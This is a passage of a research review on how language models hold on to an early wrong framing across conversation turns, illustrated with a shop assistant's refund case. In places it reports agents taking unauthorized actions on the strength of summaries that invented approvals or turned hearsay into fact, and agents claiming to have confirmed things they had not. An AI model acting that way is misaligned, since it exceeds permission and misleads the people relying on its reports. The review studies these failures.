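| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 40.0 |
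| Telling the model to think carefully | 36.8 | 43.0 |
| Adding background knowledge | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Asking the model to improve its answer | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| Further training on unanchored conversations | 33.3 | 37.0 |
| Contrasting early and final layers when choosing words | 37.5–38.5 | 38.0–40.0 |
| Having the model set its own standard before answering | 24.7 | 40.8 |

With only about 100 questions, a difference of two or three points means little. Setting a standard first produced the clearest improvement, but only in one of the two models. General advice to be careful didn't help either model, and asking for a second attempt made the results worse, perhaps because the anchor was still in the conversation.

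In Kraishan's tests, longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring either, but the tests covered a narrow range of reasoning lengths. The limits went up to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but at the highest limit Claude Haiku 4.5 used only about 620 on average and GPT-5.1 about 118. Two other models ignored the limits.

Asking the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering did slightly better. It reduced anchoring in all five of Kraishan's scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). For a shop's assistant, the equivalent might be to write down "the customer called this a refund" as one fact among several, though none of these studies tested that.

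Jhang asked for five weighted estimates, in the hope that several answers would depend less on the anchor than one. The model writes all five in one reply, so each can depend on those before it, unlike answers from five separate people. On Jhang's index of the anchor's influence, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full), Qwen3-8B fell from 0.946 to 0.338, but gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.039 to 0.197. A shop that wants its assistant to list several possible categories should therefore test the instruction on the model it actually uses.

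### From numbers to categories

A spin of a wheel gives no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has on people's estimates is a mistake. Even in people, the effect of numbers that merely happen to be nearby is doubtful. A contributor to the forum discussion *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* cites a 2008 finding of this kind that a much larger replication failed to reproduce. But a customer's word "refund" is real evidence about what the customer needs. An assistant that ignored it would do worse, so the mistake is giving it too much weight, not using it at all.

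Suppose that nine in ten customers with an ordinary return use the word "refund", and that three in ten do so when a stranger has accessed their account. (These figures are invented.) The word then triples the odds that the case is an ordinary return rather than fraud. If the customer then mentions an unfamiliar address, the assistant should consider how often customers in each group would report one. If it reasons instead that this is a refund case and the courier must have made a mistake, it counts the word twice, first as evidence for a return and then as a reason to dismiss evidence against one.

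In the Basel trial, students gave too much weight to a family doctor's opinion. Such an opinion deserves some weight, but this one came from a phone call, and students who didn't have it got the right answer 92% of the time from the same patient. The facts were sufficient, yet the label changed most of the answers. When the facts are ambiguous, the label should change some answers, and it is much harder to say how many is too many.

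The trial's figures also give a rough estimate of how reliable a label must be to help. The correct diagnosis added one right answer among 52 students, while the wrong one removed 34. At those rates, passing on the family doctor's diagnosis would improve the students' accuracy only if the doctor was right more than 97% of the time. The threshold would be lower in a harder case, where a correct label would help more. Labels can also save effort, as students with the correct diagnosis asked five questions instead of seven. The trial doesn't show how often family doctors are wrong, so it isn't enough to decide whether hospitals should withhold their diagnoses.

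A few studies of language models use words, or numbers that carry information, as cues. In *The Silent Judge*, researchers asked two models to compare pairs of texts with attached labels, such as "Expert" or "Unknown", that were unrelated to the texts' quality. The labels shifted the models' verdicts, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the labels. An assistant's stated reasons may therefore not show that the first label determined its judgment.

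A record of an earlier judgment can have the same effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026) found across 192,000 evaluations that including a previous score in the background information moved a model's new score toward it. This resembles a handoff in which the next agent sees the label "refund" before reading the conversation. If that agent agrees, the shop can't treat its agreement as an independent second opinion.

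A suggestion can also gain influence without new evidence. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) reports that after a user had suggested a price, asking "Are you sure?" often led Claude to drop its own recommendation and adopt the user's, even when the user's price was implausible. ChatGPT changed its recommendation more cautiously. A customer who merely repeats "I just want my refund" might similarly lead an assistant that had begun to suspect fraud to drop that suspicion.

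Categories also differ from numbers in that a numerical estimate can move a little toward an anchor, whereas there is no halfway point between a return and harassment. A label may raise the probability of the wrong category for several turns without changing anything the assistant writes, until it changes a close decision. The methods that measure probabilities would detect this earlier than those that count final answers.

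In Wu and colleagues' customer-service tests, agents scored lower when the customer suggested a mistaken remedy. These tests resemble the refund case more closely than slot-machine tasks do. But an agent might go along with the customer's remedy because it gives the idea too much weight or because it is reluctant to contradict the customer. To tell which, researchers could include the same remedy in the case as a menu choice that the customer didn't make, and see whether scores fall as much.

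## How well assistants recover from an early wrong framing

A wrong first label does little harm if the assistant drops it once the facts stop fitting. Researchers have tested something close to this by giving models a problem piece by piece and checking whether the final answer accounts for every piece. Models usually do worse than when they get all the pieces at once, but the gap varies widely between models and tasks, and in some medical tests it had almost disappeared by the last turn.

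### One request spread over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete tasks into pieces called shards. In one task, Jay wants 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and adds at most one fact per turn. The right answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will get three, and must then give up that answer.

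A small language model plays the user and picks whichever fact best fits the conversation, so it can respond to a relevant question. Nobody tells the assistant that more facts are coming. Another program sorts each reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question or an answer attempt, and the researchers score every attempt. The conversation ends when an attempt is right or no facts are left.

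The team tested 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries, calls to other software, answers to math problems, table captions and summaries of documents. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions, which each model attempted ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. When the models got all the shards in one bulleted list, their scores were 95.1% of those on the original wording, so the rewriting had lost little information. When they got the shards turn by turn, they scored 39% lower on average than with the original. GPT-4.1, for instance, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

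Laban and colleagues computed two measures from the ten repeated runs to find out what kind of loss this was. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, which with ten runs is roughly its second-best score. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one. A model that solves a task in six runs out of ten has an average of 60, an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Turn-by-turn delivery lowered aptitude by only 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%. The models could usually still solve the task, but whether they did in a given conversation depended much more on chance.

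A shop that tests its assistant once on the gift-note case and gets a good result has therefore learned little, because the next customer could send the same messages and get a question about packaging. Even without deliberate randomness in their word choices, two OpenAI models had a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs, because a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

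The models seem to have struggled partly because they answered too soon. On the Python and math tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model made its first attempt in the opening fifth and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. (On the other tasks, the models mostly tried an answer right away, so there was nothing to compare.) The models chose when to answer, so some of this gap may come from tasks that invite a quick mistake. But the final answers also show signs of earlier guesses. Even the correct programs from these conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written from a single message.

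However, models don't always try to answer right away. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that in a similar test, where the assistant could use retrieved documents, it tried to answer in 44.2% of replies and asked for clarification in 40.7%.

Even a short conversation can cause the loss. Laban and colleagues presented the same 31 instructions in one to eight pieces, and two GPT-4o models became much less reliable with only two pieces. These instructions were more complex than most, so splitting a simpler request in two might do less damage. The customer in the running example needs three messages to mention everything.

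Repeating the facts recovered some of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with the original request and 59.1 when the facts arrived turn by turn. The average rose to 65.3 when the user repeated all the earlier facts at every turn, and to 76.6 when the user finished by saying that the previous answers were wrong and listing everything again. A sentence in the model's instructions saying that users may leave things out, and that it could ask, raised the average by only about one point.

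### Results for newer models

Laban and colleagues first published these results in May 2025, and the strongest models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the best models. In early 2026, the team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python.

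*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) reports results for five models, including GPT-4o and newer ones. Their scores fell by 13.7 points (Luna) to 22.4 points (Qwen). Because these figures aren't percentages of the original scores, they don't show whether the effect has shrunk further since the retest. All five models lost relatively heavily on database queries and on calls to other software. A support assistant makes such calls whenever it looks up an order or issues a refund.

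A broader check suggests that the problem is fading but hasn't gone. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 models released up to September 2026 and classed 44% as expired, meaning that no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. Trouble with instructions spread over several turns had weakened but not expired.

### When the user's aim changes

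In all these tests, the user wants the same thing throughout. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) simulates users whose requests change. They can reveal a new detail ("I am vegan"), revise an old one (Brooklyn instead of New York) or switch to a related task (from finding a restaurant to booking a table).

The researchers built each conversation backward from an existing problem with a known answer, which became the user's final request. A language model then invented earlier tasks that could plausibly lead to that request, and initial values for some details that the user would later revise. Most of the user's messages came from templates with openings such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". The researchers scored only the last answer, using the original problem's checker.

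In the main test, each kind of change happened twice, so the conversation had six changes over seven turns. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved when given only the final request, then the percentage it solved after six changes.

| Model | Math | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
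| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

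The zeros for software repair are weak evidence about framing because Tack and colleagues limited the number of tool calls per turn, and GPT-5.1, for one, used up its allowance searching through files. The math results are easier to interpret. Every model solves these primary-school problems almost perfectly in one message, yet each lost between 16 and 22 points.

In math, accuracy fell as the number of changes of any kind grew, and it fell fastest with task switches. GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the math problems after two reveals, 97% after two revisions and 87.5% after two switches. It also did worst after switches on database queries, but in search it did much worse after two reveals (46%) than after two switches (62%).

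Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 to identify the user's current aim after each turn of the math conversations. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% after two switches. Having the correct aim wasn't always enough, though. When GPT-5.5 got a full and correct statement of the current request at every turn, its score on database queries after two switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored with the final request alone. The customer-service agents in Wu and colleagues' tests showed a similar gap between identifying the user's aim and acting on it.

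### Diagnosing before the evidence is in

Medical cases are closer to the refund problem, because a diagnosis is a category that later evidence can overturn. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 written cases from existing question sets into pieces and gave them to 11 models. In one version, the model received the question and the possible answers first, was told to wait until it had enough evidence, and could change its answer later. In the other, the question came only after all the evidence.

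Although the models were instructed to wait, more than 55% of answers came within the first two turns. In nine-turn conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered at turn 6.5 on average and GPT-5-mini at turn 3.7. Med42-70B, a medical model, always answered at the first turn in these conversations. Its first answers were right in 40.7% of these cases, compared with 90.7% when it saw the whole case at once.

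Fang and colleagues conclude that delaying the question greatly improves accuracy, but they compare a first answer based on partial evidence with an answer based on all of it, so an improvement would be expected. Final answers are a better test of whether answering early causes lasting harm. On the largest set of 600 cases, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right 76.5% of the time, but its last was right 94.8% of the time, almost the same as the 95.0% it achieved when the question came at the end. Answering early did reduce Med42-70B's final accuracy, which was 68.3%, compared with 79.0% when the question came last.

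On those 600 cases, GPT-5-mini changed a wrong first answer to a right final one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, abandoned a right answer more often (16.0%) than it corrected a wrong one (9.6%).

It isn't clear why GPT-5-mini recovered so well when the models in Laban's tests did not. It is newer than most of them, and it was invited to revise its answer. The format may also have helped. The possible diagnoses were listed from the start, so the model never had to generate an alternative, and changing a multiple-choice answer takes less work than rewriting a program.

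Laboratory results also prompted early answers. The researchers moved these results to different points in ten-turn cases and recorded when GPT-5-mini first answered. When the results came at turn 2, it answered immediately in 75.0% of cases, compared with 13.9% when they came at turn 5 and 8.3% when they came at turn 10. The effect was stronger for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory results (88.0% at turn 2) than for others (45.5%), but early answers were wrong more often for the others. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases, so the difference between the two groups of diseases is uncertain.

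A shop's order record could have the same effect. Once the assistant finds a matching order within the return window, it has everything the refund procedure requires, even though the record doesn't show whether the customer placed the order.

### Repeating an answer that a clue has ruled out

*The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, November 2026), a study of questions about videos, can locate the point at which a model failed to revise its answer, which a lower final score doesn't show. A typical question is "Which object in this video am I thinking of?", followed by true clues such as "It collides with something blue." Together the clues fit only one answer, and the model can see the video frames throughout.

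Across 10,023 questions and 18 models, giving the clues one per turn reduced accuracy to 75.2% of its level when the whole question came in one paragraph. Giving the same clues as a plain list reduced it only to 97.0% of that level. For most questions, the researchers could also identify the clue that first ruled out the model's previous answer, and they counted how often the model still repeated that answer.

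GPT-5.4, which ran with its reasoning turned off, repeated the refuted answer 14.7% of the time. The figures for Grok-4.3, o3 and GPT-4.1 were 20.7%, 22.4% and 29.4%. The 14 models with downloadable weights ranged from 29.0% to 65.0%. In 53.8% of cases, GPT-5.4 switched to an answer that fitted all the clues so far. In the remaining 31.5%, it dropped the refuted answer without giving one that fitted.

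The longer a model had stuck with a wrong answer, the less likely it was to drop it. Some researchers call this persistence contextual inertia. On average, models abandoned a wrong answer 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5% of the time after giving it four or more times in a row. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce long runs of wrong answers. To test for a direct effect, Suresh and colleagues replaced the earlier replies of six models with a wrong answer. All six then did worse, by between 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 28.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

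In the main test, the clues came in a fixed order whatever the model said, so the researchers also tested three models on 150 questions with a user who responded to wrong guesses by choosing a true clue that ruled them out. The models still scored 10.0 to 23.3 points lower than when they got all the clues at once.

### How far this applies to the refund case

None of these studies tests exactly the mistake in the running example. Laban and colleagues required the first message to state the overall goal correctly, so their models made mistakes with the details of a task they had already identified, such as writing a Python function. The refund customer's first message points to the wrong kind of problem, and only the later details show this. Recovery could be harder in this case because the assistant has more to undo, or easier because a note from a former partner stands out more than another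 condition in a math problem.

In the task switches Tack and colleagues studied, the user gives every detail of the old task before asking directly for the new one. The refund customer mentions an address and a note but doesn't ask for anything new, and may still want the same thing as before. To respond well, the assistant has to work out for itself that these facts could mean the problem is different.

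The medical and video tests do require the model to draw such a conclusion, but from much stronger evidence. A clue in the video study can rule out an answer. An unfamiliar address only makes an ordinary return less likely, so an assistant that keeps the refund framing after hearing about it may well be right. The medical cases contain enough evidence to settle on one diagnosis, but the customer's three messages don't settle anything, so the best response is to ask a question. Scoring that rewards only a correct final answer gives no direct credit for doing so.

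The scoring also doesn't account for the harm of acting early. Laban and colleagues counted a conversation's best attempt, and Tack and colleagues counted the last answer. Under either rule, an assistant that refunded the former partner at turn 2 and recognized the harassment at turn 4 could get full marks. Fang and colleagues' figures for first answers are a better guide for write actions such as refunds. Their figures for final answers, which are much more encouraging, are more relevant to mistakes the assistant can still correct in the chat.

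The simulated users also differ from real ones in that they eventually supply every fact and never give up. Laban and colleagues therefore think their results understate the losses in real conversations, and The Decoder reports that Laban expects steeper drops when users change their minds. In Tack and colleagues' simulations, switching tasks hurt performance more than revealing details in math and database queries, but revising a detail did not. Neither team tested this with real users. Real customers can also object when they see a mistake, as the Keeta customer did when the agent looked up the wrong order, but models sometimes fail even after an explicit correction.

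Evidence from real users' questions is more limited. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from patients' real questions and follow-ups, reports that every model it tested scored lower after the first turn. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100. But this doesn't show that the first answers caused the drop, since the follow-up questions may simply be harder.

So it is still unknown how often a current assistant would ask who placed the order after it had already asked about the packaging. A shop could find out by giving the assistant the customer's three messages together in some tests and one at a time in others. If the assistant asked only when it got the messages together, the earlier turns would be the cause, and rereading the whole conversation should help. If it asked in neither case, it would be giving the address and the note too little weight from the start, and repeating them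 would probably not help much.

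## Why a correction is added to the old framing instead of replacing it

An assistant can acknowledge a correction and still give an answer shaped by the original mistake. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who wants help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes smooth executive prose. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem and must say why a rollout failed. The assistant adds root causes and fixes to the existing memo, which still plays down the failure because it was written for a board.

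In the refund case, if the assistant asked about packaging right after the customer mentioned a former partner, that question would be residue, a trace of the abandoned framing in a later answer. The assistant hasn't forgotten the correction, because it is only one message old.

### Early posterior collapse

Lin and colleagues, a team at Meta, treat a conversation as a problem of inference. While a request is ambiguous, the assistant should keep several framings open and give each a probability. When the user clarifies, it should update them with Bayes' rule:

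p(framing after the correction) ∝ p(correction if the framing is right) × p(framing before the correction)

The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant gives a 60% probability to an ordinary return and 40% to a stranger having used the account. The customer then says, "I never ordered this." Perhaps one in a hundred customers with an ordinary return would say that, compared with half of those whose account a stranger has used. The products are 0.006 and 0.2, and after scaling, the probability of an ordinary return falls to about 3%.

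If the assistant had already put the return at 99.99%, the same calculation would leave it at 99.5%. Lin and colleagues call this kind of failure early posterior collapse ("posterior" means a probability that takes the evidence into account). The assistant behaves as if it were certain before the facts justify it, and the correction then fails to remove the framing. The researchers infer the probabilities from the model's answers and don't measure them inside the model, so the term describes only its behavior.

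Their term for residue is "old-hypothesis contamination", and their simplest formula for it is:

residue = max(0, support for the old framing – support for the corrected framing)

Support here means how well an answer fits a framing. Taken literally, the formula gives a zero to an answer that mostly fits the corrected framing but still includes one stray question about packaging. In the experiments, a language model instead scored how much of the old framing remained in an answer's wording, meaning or structure, where 0 meant none.

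### How much of the old framing remains

The main test had 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding. Each task began with a request that could mean several things, and a later turn clarified which meaning was intended. Lin and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and also used Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge.

Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash both succeeded on fewer tasks when the ambiguous request came before the clarification than when it came after, even though the information was equivalent. Gemini-2.5-Pro's success rate fell from 50.0% to 42.8%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 55.4% to 45.7%. Gemini-2.5-Pro met the explicit requirements equally often in both orders (about 74%), so ignoring stated requirements doesn't explain its lower success rate.

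Lin and colleagues don't treat this as proof of their account. Order can matter for other reasons, such as recency bias, the tendency to give the latest text extra weight. Recency bias should have helped when the clarification came last, but other position effects could still be involved. Residue also didn't rise consistently in both models when the ambiguous request came first.

The differences between kinds of task were larger. The table's success and residue columns come from conversations that began with the ambiguous request, and the other two columns come from a separate comparison of models' statements about a correction with their behavior.

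| Task | Success | Residue score | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 | 93.5% | 86.4% |

Coding left about twice as much residue of the old framing as writing. A writer can replace a sentence without touching the rest, whereas an early assumption in a program may affect its data format, its functions and everything that calls them. A support case is probably more like a program, because the return reason, the refund and the automatic emails all depend on the case type.

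In coding tasks, models acknowledged corrections 7.1 points more often than they acted on them. In writing tasks, they more often revised without comment. Across all tasks, the gap was only 2.5 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and it was reversed for Gemini-2.5-Flash. An apology is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has changed its approach.

Both models come from the same family, which is now well behind the best models, and one of them graded its own answers. Lin and colleagues ask for tests on other model families and for human graders.

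### Why the old content keeps its influence

Newer models make similar mistakes. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 tasks from Laban and colleagues' tests so that the user proposed a change and then accepted or rejected it. In one task, Greta gets a $2,400 paycheck, puts half of it into retirement savings and spends 20% on her car. The user suggested 21% for the car, then approved the change. Claude Sonnet 5 still used 20% and answered that Greta had $720 left instead of $696. In another task, GPT-5.6 Luna used a pay rate the user had just rejected.

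Across eight models, accuracy averaged 55.4% with no proposal, 49.9% after an accepted change and 47.4% after a rejected one. But accuracy also fell to 51.0% after two neutral questions about the same detail, so an accepted change lowered it only about one point more than extra conversation did. The errors are stronger evidence. Among answers that were right without the proposal and wrong with it, Chen and colleagues found the replaced detail in 31% after an accepted change and the rejected detail in 60% after a rejected one. The check counted any mention, even in an explanation, so some of these mentions may be harmless.

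The old detail also lowered accuracy when the task, the proposal and the decision all came in a single message. Accuracy was 5.7 points lower for accepted changes and 7.5 points lower for rejected ones than when the user simply stated the task. The model had no earlier reply to copy, so outdated text seems to have some influence just by being present.

Psychologists call a similar effect in human memory proactive interference, where older information makes newer information harder to recall. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that when a value is updated repeatedly, models asked for the latest value tend to return an earlier one. As the number of updates grows, the wrong answers come from earlier updates. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that early information interfered more than later information in all 39 models it tested. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of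 uncertainty.

In longer conversations, the assistant's own replies probably add to the problem. Each time a language model generates a word, it uses a mechanism called attention to weight the earlier text. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined these weights in agents that navigated mazes, shopped online and played games. At each position in a new reply, the model gave disproportionate weight to words at the same position in its earlier replies. As the history grew, attention to the agent's own replies rose, while attention to the other side of the conversation, here mostly feedback from the environment, stayed about the same.

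Language models readily pick up patterns from examples in their input. In a long conversation, the examples are the model's own earlier replies, including the bad ones, so it tends to produce more replies like them. Wan and colleagues call this conversational inertia. A refund assistant that has already asked two questions about the parcel may ask a third because it is copying the first two.

Attention weights alone can't show what caused a reply, but removing old turns did improve results. Qwen3-8B's average across eight tasks rose from 54.4 with its full history to 68.9 when the software cleared all but the latest turn each time the history reached 12 turns. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48.3 to 59.2 and GPT-4o-mini from 64.6 to 71.1. Adding a written summary of the cleared turns didn't help further, which suggests that the gain came mostly from removing the history. However, these are small or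 older models, and clearing led to failures when a task depended on an early fact. The gift note in the refund case could be such a fact.

### How summaries turn guesses into facts

A summary removes old turns but can preserve the framing that produced them. Lin and colleagues found that 62.5% of summaries presented an open question as settled. They classed only 5% as contaminated by the wrong framing, so the summaries more often left out uncertainty than repeated the wrong framing. Giving models a summary instead of the raw history raised success from 43.2% to 48.7%, but also raised the residue score from 0.177 to 0.228.

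*FACTWASH* (2026) calls this kind of loss "factwashing", where a rewrite keeps a claim but drops the sign that it was hearsay. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) shows a commercial memory tool turning the remark that "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into a record stating as fact that Alice had administrator clearance. Agents then gave her access she shouldn't have had. Writing "rumor has it" in the record stopped four of five models from granting any access, but attributing a confident claim to "a user" made little difference to most of them. An "unverified" label worked unreliably. When the agents could also consult a staff directory, the three models tested made the right decision every time.

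In the shop example, the equivalent record is "customer placed the order", which the assistant may have inferred only from the word "refund". The order log could be the second source if it shows which device and address the buyer used.

Summaries also contain plans. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 summaries from agents that used simulated apps. A second model could find no source for 67.7% of the entries listed as unfinished work or for 86.1% of those listed as pending user requests. These figures are inflated, because the user's original request didn't count as a source. But in 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent's mistake was to carry out a specific entry in the summary. One user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary shortened this to sending the movie list, so the agent sent every title. An agent could likewise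 act on "Next step: issue refund" after the reason for the refund has disappeared.

Invented permissions seem to be rarer. In Chu (2026), *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, two small models wrote a false approval in 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries they left for the next agent. One of these summaries recorded a manager's approval of a change that the manager had since withdrawn. When Chu replaced such sentences with neutral text, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in 48 runs of a later set. A shop that issues thousands of refunds would still encounter the error.

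An agent may also mistake a summary's conclusion for its own finding. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) reran one coding session from the point just before compaction. The agent had already found a way to do its task, but 26 of 35 summaries stated as fact that the task was impossible. Some agents then wrote that they had confirmed this earlier. With the full history, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs, compared with 13 of 35 after a summary. However, the summary's wording was not clearly linked to which runs recovered, so the wording may not be what misled the agents.

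Models are more likely to keep uncertainty in a summary when the original notes state it in a labeled field rather than an aside. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 uncertain claims in both forms and had models compress them, along with other notes, to 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the uncertainty in 30% of the labeled versions and 14% of those that put it in parentheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56% and 41%. Longer asides did no better than short ones. Most real summaries are longer, so they should lose less of the uncertainty, but labels may also help less.

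### Telling the assistant to start again

If the assistant is building on an outdated framing, telling it to discard that framing should help. Lin and colleagues tested this by telling the model, after the clarification, to drop its earlier assumptions and start over from the corrected request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the residue score fell from 0.100 to zero.

These percentages would fit about 40 conversations per condition, which would make the improvement four more successes. Most answers still failed, so residue can't have been the only problem. *Learning to Forget* (2026) also provides contrary evidence, since telling models to ignore earlier values only marginally reduced proactive interference in its tests. Those tests involve many similar values, whereas a customer usually makes one correction, which may be easier to follow.

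Lin and colleagues also compared four ways of responding to an ambiguous request.

| Policy | Committed to a wrong framing | Residue score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0.0% | 0.40 |
| Ask, then rebuild from the reply | 0.0% | 0.00 |

The zeros in the middle column are almost automatic, because an assistant that asks before answering has nothing to commit to yet. The residue scores are more informative, because they show that asking first still left some of the old framing in the final answer, while rebuilding removed it. But the figures could come from as few as about ten conversations per policy. Lin and colleagues also present both experiments as checks on their explanation, not as a solution.

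Keeping a written list of possible framings did not work as a substitute. Models that kept one had a residue score of 1.029, compared with 0.177 for plain conversation history. Increasing the list from one framing to five raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's success from 4.7% to 19.1% but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 22.6% to 5.0%. A list that only grows keeps the wrong framing in view, so the assistant also has to remove framings. A record limited to a single current framing did badly too, with a residue score of 0.295, perhaps because the model had to commit to a framing to write it down.

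### Finding the turn that went wrong

Starting again from nothing would remove the old framing, but the customer would have to repeat everything. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, offer a more selective method called Loci. It treats each exchange as leading the assistant to a conclusion that rules out some possibilities. When the user rejects a proposal, at least one of those conclusions must be wrong. For each conclusion, Loci adds up the probabilities of the remaining possibilities that it ruled out:

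suspicion of a conclusion = total probability of the possibilities it excludes

Suppose the customer turns down the offer of a return, and three possibilities remain, with invented probabilities: a stranger in the account (50%), a former partner (30%), and a courier's mistake with an order the customer wanted (20%). The conclusion "the customer placed this order" excludes the first two, so it scores 80%. "Nobody the customer knows is involved" excludes only the former partner, so it scores 30%. "The parcel is order 4471" excludes none of them, so it scores zero. The scores can add up to more than 100% because one possibility may contradict several conclusions.

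Loci keeps conclusions with low scores, checks those with middling scores and deletes those with high scores. If 80% is a middling score, the assistant should ask, "Did you place this order yourself?" It can keep the order number without asking for it again.

In guessing games played by Llama 3.1 8B, Loci needed an average of 8.1 further interactions to reach the right answer, compared with 41.8 for starting over. It needed 46–79% fewer interactions than the best alternative in each of four subject areas. In a separate comparison, where the assistant always checked the suspected conclusion with the user, recovery took 41.1% fewer interactions when Loci chose what to check than when the model did. The misunderstanding that caused the error may also have hampered the model's diagnosis. In a test based on bookings and similar requests, starting over took only 3.2 interactions, compared with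 2.6 for Loci, because the assistant could recover lost details with simple questions.

Loci depends on a fixed aim and a complete list of possibilities. If the shop's list leaves out harassment, Loci can't find it, and if the customer's aim changes, Loci may flag a conclusion that was right at the time as a mistake. It also starts only after the user rejects something. If a stranger has used a customer's account, the customer may accept a refund, so the shop would need another trigger, such as the unfamiliar address.

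### Rebuilding the refund case

Lin and colleagues propose that after a correction, an assistant should remove the framings the correction contradicts, add any new ones it suggests, and generate a fresh answer from the updated set. They tested only text answers and left tool-using agents for later work. For a shop, the procedure also has to cover records and promises.

Suppose the assistant has opened a return, which sent a confirmation to the email address on the account. It has also promised a refund within five days of the parcel's arrival. It then asks who placed the order, and the customer replies, "Not me. I think it was my ex."

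| What to rebuild | Left over from the return | After rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Case type | Return, changed mind | Order the customer did not place; possible harassment |
| Summary | "Wants refund, parcel went to wrong address" | The customer's own words about the address and the note, with suspicions marked as suspicions |
| Promised steps | Refund within five days | Refund on hold until someone checks who paid; customer told about the change |
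| Completed write actions | Return opened, confirmation sent | Return paused if the tools allow it; record of what the email revealed and who may have read it |
| Handoff note | "Refund pending" | Safety concern first, then open questions, promises and actions already taken |

The assistant should first stop anything still in progress, because a refund could go out while it is rewriting the summary. It should then check the order system to see which actions went through. An agent can accept a correction in the chat while the record stays unchanged, as happened in the Keeta case.

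The best sources for the new summary are the customer's messages and the order records. The assistant's earlier replies are needed only to list what it promised, and otherwise leaving them out should reduce the inertia that Wan and colleagues describe. Morosini and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing an assistant's own turns sometimes didn't harm the conversation.

The handoff note can use the fields Kwon tested. One entry might read "Claim: customer did not place order 4471. Source: customer, in chat. Certainty: stated, not checked", followed by the date. The former partner's involvement needs a separate entry marked "suspected", because the customer inferred it from the gift note. If both claims share one entry, a colleague can't tell which is more certain.

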